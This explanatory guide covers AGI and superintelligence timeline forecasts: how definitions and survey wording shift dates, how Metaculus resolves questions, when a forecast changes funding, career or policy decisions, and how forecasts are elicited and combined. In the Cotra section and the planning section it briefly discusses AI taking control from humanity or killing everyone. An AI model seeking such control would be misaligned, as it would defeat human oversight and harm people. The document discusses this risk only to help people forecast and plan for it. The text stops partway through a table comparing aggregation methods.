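# Making AGI and Superintelligence Timeline Forecasts Useful for Decisions, and Choosing Milestones to Track

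## What an AGI timeline forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. Research institutes, forecasting websites, AI companies, investors and bloggers all publish timelines. Some timelines are based on surveys of AI researchers, some combine the estimates of experienced forecasters, and some extend trends in computing power or in the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Governments and companies want these forecasts because important decisions depend on them, such as how quickly to write safety rules and whether to start a ten-year research programme.

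Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved sharply earlier in recent years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found this shift over about five years in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Published dates still range from 2027 into the next century. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from people using "AGI" to mean different events. Because AGI is hard to date directly, forecasters also watch milestones, observable events that should come before it, such as AI taking over the programming at a leading AI company.

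### Why one year is not enough

Properly stated, a timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that AI of a specified level will have arrived by then. The median forecast is the year in which that chance reaches 50%. Headlines tend to report only the median, which leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

The writer Scott Alexander gives three points on his probability distribution for when AGI will arrive in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The table compares his figures with an invented forecast that has the same median.

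| Year | Alexander: chance that AGI has arrived | Invented narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 1% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 75% | 99% |

Both forecasters would give 2034 if asked for a single year. But Alexander sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which the invented forecaster almost rules out. Alexander also sees a 25% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2045.

Most timelines are also skewed toward late dates. AGI cannot arrive before today but could take many decades, so the most likely single year (the mode) usually falls before the median. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, three years before his median. The gap between mode and median also caused a well-known misunderstanding of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues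 added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Forecasts also depend on conditions that forecasters do not always state. Some assume that no war, catastrophe or deliberate slowdown will interfere, while others include those possibilities in the estimate. Forecasters also differ in how much they rely on other people's judgment. Some report only their own reading of the evidence. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, and then leans towards its more cautious members. Treating his forecast and theirs as independent evidence would therefore count much of the same reasoning twice.

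### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI at the top of this section follows Sarma and colleagues' definition. OpenAI's is similar, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The RAND review lists eight definitions in all. They differ in how good the AI must be (as good as a typical worker, or as good as the best one alive) and in how much it must be able to do. Some cover only desk work. Some omit cost, so it is unclear whether a machine that does a lawyer's job at fifty times a lawyer's fee would count.

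Two stricter terms come from surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This term also covers several events. Alexander distinguishes AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields from AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. His median forecast is four years after AGI for the first and ten years after AGI for the second.

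Loosely worded definitions of AGI did little harm when AGI was far off, but they do more now because people can apply the same definition to the same model and disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast based on computing power, describes one such dispute in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because people still did useful mental work that the model could not do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. OpenAI's definition cannot settle the dispute because it has no list of work to check and no measure of "most".

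A forecast that doesn't define AGI at all is even harder to check. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, with nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"), points out that the report grades its own predictions every year and that this one contains nothing to check.

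### A capability, its deployment and its effects

Even with a fixed definition, "AGI arrives" can mean three things. Sarma and colleagues separate them:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** businesses and the public use that ability in common products and workflows.
- **Transformation:** the effects show up at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

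Computer scientists mostly forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

How long the gaps last is uncertain. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs. He expects regulation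 to lengthen the gap, but capable AI could shorten it by doing much of the installation and training that slowed the spread of computers.

Alexander's median wait from AGI to genius-level AI is four years, compared with ten for diffusion, so on his estimates genius-level AI would probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices. Someone who waits for a visible effect on employment before believing in AGI could then be seeing the effects of a system several generations old.

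In war games that RAND ran in 2024, players' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### What wording did to the Expert Survey

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. That round drew on six venues, compared with two conferences in 2022, and had about four times as many participants. The team also checked whether the results were biased by who chose to reply.

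Some of the researchers gave dates for HLMI and others for full automation of labour. The median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

The gap is more likely to come from people picturing different things when they read "task" and "occupation" than from slow deployment. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, while "occupation" may suggest the work of a surgeon or a judge, including the parts of the job that nobody writes down. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is probably a misreading of the questions. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the answers in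 AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes both questions as being about when automation will be *feasible*, and a slow rollout cannot explain a gap between two dates of feasibility.

The RAND review also shows how easily definitions get mixed up. Its methods chapter describes HLMI in the 2023 survey as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and sets a far lower bar. A planner who took 2047 as the date for this milestone would be using the researchers' forecast for a harder one, machines that can do every task.

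Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These revisions of 13 and 48 years are large, but both are smaller than the 69-year difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

The survey team also varied the form of the answer. It gave some researchers fixed probabilities and asked for the year in which each would be reached, and gave others fixed years and asked for the probability by each. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects within a single definition can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Someone with a settled distribution in mind would give matching answers either way, so many respondents seem to have put one together on the spot.

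The forecast also depends on how the analyst combines thousands of answers. Adamczewski gave the task and occupation questions equal weight and reported the median expert, who thought automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The same set of answers therefore supports both "an even chance by 2047" and "one chance in five by 2048". The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

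The same label can also refer to different targets. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work and the condition about cost. Participants in the previous year's forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for this version, 17 years earlier than the researchers' 2047. The two groups were made up of different people and answered at different times, so nobody can tell how much of the 17-year difference comes from the definition.

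### How Metaculus settles the question

Metaculus, a website, pools predictions from a large crowd of volunteers. It must define AGI clearly because each of its questions needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Its users forecast when a "weak" and a "strong" version of AGI will arrive.

To count as weak AGI, a single system must pass four tests. It must pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and score 90% on puzzles about what pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. To count as strong AGI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly across a broad range of exam subjects,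 and score 90% on interview-level programming problems. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, which requires robotics.

Rules like these make a forecast gradable, but a system could pass all the tests without being able to replace many workers. None of the tests measures whether it can run a project for a month, learn a job by doing it or work at a sensible cost. Conversely, AI that did most of the world's office work would still fail the strong version if no robot could assemble the car. The questions also require a public announcement, so a system that a company kept to itself would not count. Sarma and colleagues think the need for checkable criteria narrows the target and so probably makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The robotics requirement, however, pushes the dates later.

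The crowd's median forecast for AGI has moved decades earlier since 2020. Sarma and colleagues report a median of about 2070 in 2020. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion website to a book about AI risk, gives later medians for "truly general AI" of 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In early 2026 the median was again about 2033, even though AI models had improved enormously in the intervening three years.

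### Targets chosen for their consequences

Cotra tries to avoid the word AGI. In January 2026 she proposed counting down to a *self-sufficient AI population* instead. This population includes AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that keep them running. If all humans suddenly died, the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, build new sources of power, and eventually invent new technology as materials ran short.

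She chose such a drastic milestone because she works on whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would also end their own existence. She also thinks phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" let people seem to agree while imagining very different things. She forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

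Whether AI counts as self-sufficient depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run the whole chain but people still built and maintained the power stations, it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI and chip companies to automate themselves as fast as they can, with a delay of no more than a couple of years after the capabilities exist. Anyone who doubts this has a factual disagreement with her, which the definition makes explicit. But nobody can test whether AI has met the definition. She expects a period when a few people still do odd jobs along the chain and no one can tell how replaceable they are. The milestone also comes too late to serve as a warning because, as she grants, AI could take effective control while still relying on people for physical work.

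Planning often calls for a milestone earlier than HLMI. Someone who wants to know by when a project must produce results cares about when AI will start to change civilisation. That could be, for example, when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, when it has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at *every* task, would probably come after most of the events such a planner worries about.

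These points could lie years apart, and people could argue for years over whether AI was already able to take over. A more precise target, such as AI that could replace 99% of the jobs people now do fully remotely, is easier to check. But forecasting it requires guessing how long the last few jobs will take to automate, including some that customers or the law may reserve for humans even if machines could do them. That guess can move the date a good deal, though it has little to do with danger or social upheaval. The vaguer target may be better for planning, but it is close to useless for scoring forecasters.

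*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists six different events that people try to date, including the development of a system with given abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Mowshowitz gave that a probability of somewhat under 50% and warned against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He added that many of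 the people changing their minds were reacting late to evidence that had been available for months.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026*, October 2026, as described by Lee | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Sentinel, November 2026, as reported by Croxton | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | AGI under the site's resolution criteria | Median about 2033 |
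| Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence | A self-sufficient AI population | More likely than not by early 2036 |

A standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave much later dates. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert put AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

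Under the institute's definition, a commercially available system must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that a company used only in-house would not qualify. A footnote to the same results describes the event differently, as AI beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

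The dates are also conditional. The institute first asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, then asked them for a year assuming that this happened. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80%. Multiplying this by the conditional probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

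Definitions explain part of the gap between Alexander's 2034 and the panel's 2050. The panel's AGI must excel in every desk occupation, be on sale and meet a cost limit, while Alexander's does not have to. These differences in definition are unlikely to explain all 16 years. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before the November revisions, so news from the months in between may also explain some of the gap between its dates and Sentinel's.

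## When a forecast changes a decision

A new forecast of when AGI will arrive matters to a decision only if it could lead someone to choose differently. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the person making it learns something first. Health economists use the same measure to decide which studies are worth funding. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* gives the example of a policy that is worth adopting if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes. A study that cut the estimate from 900 strokes to 700 would not change the decision to adopt it.

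### A slow programme and a quick one

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two AI safety research programmes. The slow programme is worth 10 units if AGI arrives more than four years from now, and nothing if AGI arrives sooner. The quick programme is worth 4 units either way. The funder thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will take more than four years.

The slow programme then has an expected value of 5 (half of 10), which is more than the quick programme's 4. If the funder knew when AGI would arrive, they would choose the slow programme if it was late and get 10, and the quick one if it was early and get 4. Each case has a 50% chance, so perfect foresight would raise the expected value from 5 to 7. The difference, 2, is called the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most that any forecast could be worth to this funder.

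Real forecasts only change the probability that AGI takes more than four years. The slow programme is the better choice as long as that probability is above 40%, because 40% of 10 is 4. Revising it from 50% to either 45% or 95% therefore doesn't change the choice.

| Chance that AGI takes more than four years | Slow programme | Quick programme | Better choice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
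| 90% | 9 | 4 | Slow | 0.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | Slow | 2.0 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | Either | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | Quick | 1.2 |

Perfect foresight is worth most when the forecast is 40%, where the two programmes look equally good. But small revisions near that point are worth little, even when they change the choice. If a funder's forecast falls from 41% to 39%, switching programmes gains only 0.1. If it falls from 50% to 10%, switching gains 3, because at 10% the slow programme is worth 1 and the quick one is still worth 4.

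The funder's choice depends on the chance of AGI within four years, not on the median forecast, so people with very different medians can agree on it. Counting from December 2026, the four years end in December 2030. Scott Alexander, whose median is 2034, puts the chance of AGI by then between 25% and 50%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose conditional median is 2050, gives about a 20% chance even by 2039. Both should choose the slow programme, because the quick one is the better choice only for someone who thinks AGI is more than 60% likely by the end of 2030.

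### The argument that most updates are irrelevant

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people in their field spend far too much time on timelines. Their argument has four steps:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe has been too high and too close for years, so it is time to work on solutions.
2. A strong plan holds up under every plausible date. An indefinite pause on developing the most capable models, for example, makes sense whether AGI is three years away or fifteen.
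3. If one plan is best under every plausible date, learning more about the date cannot change the choice.
4. A plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

They conclude that most timeline updates make no difference to anyone with a good plan. They accept that a careful estimate can help people choose their work and can persuade outsiders. But they have seen people drop promising projects that would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse.

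The third step is correct because it follows from the definition of the value of information, but few plans are best under every date. A plan can also have the same value under every date without being the best one available. The quick programme has a value of 4 no matter when AGI arrives, but at 50% the slow programme is still better on average, even though it has an even chance of achieving nothing. So it is a mistake to reject a plan just because its value depends on the date.

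The opening premise is also a forecast, because "too close" is a claim about dates. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 would have little reason to accept it. Even a campaign for a pause must make choices that depend on timing, such as whether to spend its money on the next legislative vote or on a movement that will take ten years to grow.

But the campaigners are right about the abandoned projects. People who drop them treat the median as a deadline after which nothing counts, and forget that most projects produce something before they finish. If the slow programme were worth 3 units even when AGI came early, it would beat the quick one whenever the chance of a late arrival was above about 14%, down from 40%.

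Defenders of timeline research and the campaigners also disagree about whether forecasts help persuade people. The defenders point out that most people who will make the important decisions have not spent years following AI, and that forecasts have helped get governments to take AGI seriously. The campaigners reply that dates make people panic and lead them to argue about the forecast instead of the danger. Both sides base their claims mostly on experience.

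### Choices that depend on the date

One common choice is whether to take a long course of training or start work immediately. *Timelines to what?*, an essay about AI and careers, considers a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028. It assumes the degree would make its holder 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036. Suppose transformative AI (AI that changes the course of civilisation) arrives at the end of 2033, the essay's illustrative median. Someone who starts work immediately works for seven years before then. Someone who studies first works for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven. The degree would therefore be the better choice if AI arrived a year later, and the worse one if it arrived a year earlier.

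When the essay replaces the single date with a distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The essay then argues that planners should estimate when important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when AI will arrive, because people will make such decisions both before and after its arrival. It takes rough shares for each period from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and adjusts them for how much one person can achieve in that period. It counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. Work after 2036 counts for a third as much.

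| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

With the unadjusted shares, starting work immediately scores 60 up to 2036 (15 + 25 + 20), and the degree scores 63 (1.4 times 45). After the adjustment, immediate work scores 87 and the degree about 60. The essay says its multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But immediate work scores higher as long as effort before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as effort in the following eight years, so the reversal doesn't require a factor of three. This student's choice depends on how much more useful early work is, which a better forecast of AGI wouldn't settle.

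Funders have a similar choice between spending now and investing the money to spend later. One model from the early 2020s compared two forecasts, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. It scored each spending plan by the probability that AGI would go well, with a discount for later dates. If a funder was certain of the medium forecast but the short one was correct, switching to the right plan raised the score from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. Correcting the opposite mistake raised it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. But when a funder's confidence in one forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, the gain was close to zero. The model's inputs were guesses, so these percentages are rough. Still, they support a weaker version of the campaigners' argument, in which most small updates are irrelevant but a large one can matter a lot.

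The date advanced AI arrives also determines who will be in government at the time. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term. He gave 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. Someone who expects the crucial decisions before January 2029 should get to know officials already in office, while someone who expects them in the late 2030s would do better to train young specialists and work with both parties. Preparing only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore outcomes to which Kokotajlo gave a combined 65% chance.

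### 80,000 Hours changes its strategy

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on socially useful careers, changed its strategy substantially in 2025. The main reason, given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, was that its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. Most of them would not have predicted this five years earlier.

The organisation decided to focus its active effort on helping the transition to AGI go well. It would do little or no research into careers outside AI and would rarely publish anything new on other subjects. It kept its old articles online and continued to list other kinds of work on its job board, though with stricter standards. It also went ahead with a general career guide, because the text was nearly ready and it had a book deal.

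80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the forecast changed how much effort it put into AI, not its ranking. The decision made sense if AGI by 2030 was likely enough to justify giving up other work, even if the probability was below 50%. The organisation also acted because few people were working on the risks and governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so it might have moved some way in this direction even with a later forecast.

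Critics objected to using Metaculus's AGI forecast as part of the evidence because the site's criteria had gaps, and 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. Others worried that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI levelled off at an impressive but manageable level.

80,000 Hours called the change a bet and said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but gave only general examples. A forum user, untanglerfish, suggested that it specify in advance what would make it return to its old focus, such as AI investment falling below a specified amount or models not passing a specified benchmark by 2030.

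### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and individual forecasters also have wide distributions. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

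Given this uncertainty, Ord warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not carry on as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it may not clear until the events are under way. He wants governments to prepare for AI arriving early while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

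Slow projects look more worthwhile when judged against a broad distribution of arrival dates than against the median alone. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% loss will often leave the choice unchanged. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI.

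People who favour short-timeline work argue that probabilities alone understate its importance. They say early efforts have more leverage, as assumed in the master's example, and work designed for an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late. Work designed for a 2040 arrival is less likely to help if AGI comes in 2029. This is a good reason for many individuals to plan for an early arrival, but a weaker one for a whole field, which can fund quick and slow projects at the same time and gains less from each additional quick one.

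For some decisions, the gap between short and long timelines no longer matters. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, observed that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years, and argued that preparation should start immediately because it could take decades. Their opponents saw no sign that such AI would arrive within 30 years and thought preparation would be a waste of time. By 2025, many people on the "long" side predicted human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. That forecast was once the argument for starting work, so both camps now have a reason to begin. They can still disagree about how fast to prepare and what to give up to do so. Toner's point also applies only to sceptics who moved that far, and many of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have not.

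In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Robust policies are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. They include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only under certain forecasts. For example, strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it isn't. Language models drafted most of the review, which Sarma and colleagues then checked and revised.

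The two groups overlap. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives before 2030, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. A testing institute that takes five years to build is a slow programme, so building one is a robust choice only if AGI is more than five years away. The labour policies have a similar problem. A government can wait for signs of job losses before it pays out extra unemployment insurance, but it needs years beforehand to pass the laws and build the payment systems.

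### Preparing too early and preparing too late

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If governments prepare and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will only have paid early for experts and testing centres that are useful anyway.

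Early preparation can have greater downsides than this suggests. Money spent preparing for AGI can't be spent on present problems. Rules written too soon can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and restrict AI tools that people use for defence. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. These harms are spread across many people and hard to trace, so they are easy to overlook beside a vivid catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues also note that, taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

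The value of preparing earlier depends on both the size of the loss it could prevent and the chance that AGI arrives when the earlier start would help. Suppose a safety institution takes five years to build and is useless until complete. Starting in December 2026 instead of a year later helps only if AGI arrives in 2032, after the early version would be ready and before the later one. Alexander's forecast puts 25 percentage points on the seven years between 2027 and 2034, an average of about 3.6 points a year. If being unprepared would cause a loss of 100 units, starting a year earlier saves about 3.6 units on average. That is worthwhile if the earlier start costs 1 unit, but not if it costs 10.

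Waiting also brings better information. Millner and Heyen (2017) modeled how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. The decision-maker does better the more closely their choices fit current conditions. They can change course in every period, but a sudden change costs more than the same change made gradually. In each period they also receive new forecasts of every future period, and the accuracy of each forecast depends on how far ahead it looks. If the periods are years, a forecast for ten years from now is replaced nine times before the tenth year arrives. Millner and Heyen found that accuracy about the near future can matter much more than accuracy about the distant future, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

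People often want a long-range forecast even if it is unreliable. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, recalled colleagues whose month-ahead forecasts did no better than chance. When they asked to stop, they learned that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

The result applies well to decisions that people can revise, such as the size of a research budget or the number of staff at a testing institute. It applies poorly to preparations that take years and cannot be hurried, and to irreversible losses, such as AI taking control from humanity. Long-range forecasts are therefore most useful for slow or irreversible choices. For decisions it can revise, a government may gain more from frequently checking what AI can do now, even though each check is imperfect.

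### Forecasts conditional on a policy

People can't decide what to do from a probability alone. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on why so few organisations use forecasts, points out that forecasters answer "will Y happen?" while people making strategy ask "should we do X?" A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 still doesn't know whether export controls, a research programme or a treaty would change that probability or make the outcome safer.

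Conditional forecasts help to close this gap. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, for its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

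The researchers then asked what would happen if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and AI developers added safeguards to their models. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that with both measures, the experts' estimates fell back close to the original level.

The new abilities add 1.2 percentage points of risk each year, or 1,200 expected deaths a year if an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. The experts thought the two measures would remove most of that added risk, so a government can compare this benefit with the cost of screening. The 1.5% figure alone would have given it a reason to worry but no way to make that comparison. The estimates are still judgments, and nobody will be able to check most of them, because only one combination of abilities and policies will occur.

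The wording of the condition also needs care. Suppose governments would agree to pause AI development only after an AI system had caused a disaster. Forecasters would then give a high chance of disaster in worlds with a pause, even if pausing made the world safer. A reader could easily conclude that pauses are dangerous. To estimate the effect of a pause, forecasters have to compare two worlds that are alike until one of them adopts it. For AGI, they could usefully estimate how its arrival date and dangers would change if governments restricted chip exports, or if the leading companies agreed to slow down.

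### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. A forecast of early AGI attracts money and talent to AI companies, which may bring AGI closer. The same forecast may also alarm governments into passing rules that delay AGI. Predictions that AGI is far away can discourage investment or make people complacent about safety.

The best-known example in computing of a forecast that changed decisions is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s, and companies planned their research to keep up. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to that pace would fall behind its competitors. The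 shared forecast helped chipmakers coordinate investments years ahead. A shared forecast of when AGI will arrive could help safety researchers and regulators in the same way, but it could also convince each AI company that its rivals are about to build it first.

A warning can also prevent or delay the event it predicts. If governments slow development because of a forecast of AGI in 2029, and AGI arrives in 2035, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. The AI Futures Project partly avoided this problem in November 2026 by forecasting what would happen unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. A government considering a slowdown needs that forecast and a second one that assumes the slowdown happens.

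## How forecasts of distant events are elicited and scored

A government that wants forecasts like these has to collect them and decide whose to trust. Forecasting researchers have methods for both, developed mostly on questions whose answers are known within about a year. Collecting forecasts works much the same way for AGI, but checking them is far harder because nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 in time to learn from the result.

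### Collecting the forecasts

The organiser first writes a question with resolution criteria. One test of the wording is whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what any part of it means.

The organiser then asks for numbers, either as quantiles (the years by which AGI is 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% likely to have arrived) or as probabilities by given years. Forecasters gave different answers to the two forms in the Expert Survey, so it helps to ask for both and let each forecaster resolve any conflict between their answers.

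People easily misjudge the probability of AGI by a given year because they misjudge how risk accumulates. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, provided it hasn't already arrived, should give it a 65% chance of arriving within the decade. The formula is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, where *f* is the yearly probability and *T* is the number of years. Adding the yearly figures would give 100%, and averaging them would give 10%.

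Rounding can also distort the answers. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were instructed to round anything below 5% down to zero, so a 4% risk looked the same as no risk. Tetlock and colleagues report that 65% of all answers were zero.

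Next, the organiser collects the forecasters' reasons, shares them with the group and lets everyone revise their forecasts. This spreads useful facts and reveals when two people have read the question differently, but it may not produce agreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other to change its views much.

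### Combining the answers

Suppose five people put the probability of AGI arriving by the end of 2030 at 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The table shows three ways to combine their answers, and what happens if the most sceptical person says 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Method | Combined forecast | If the lowest answer is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.2% | 24.0% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
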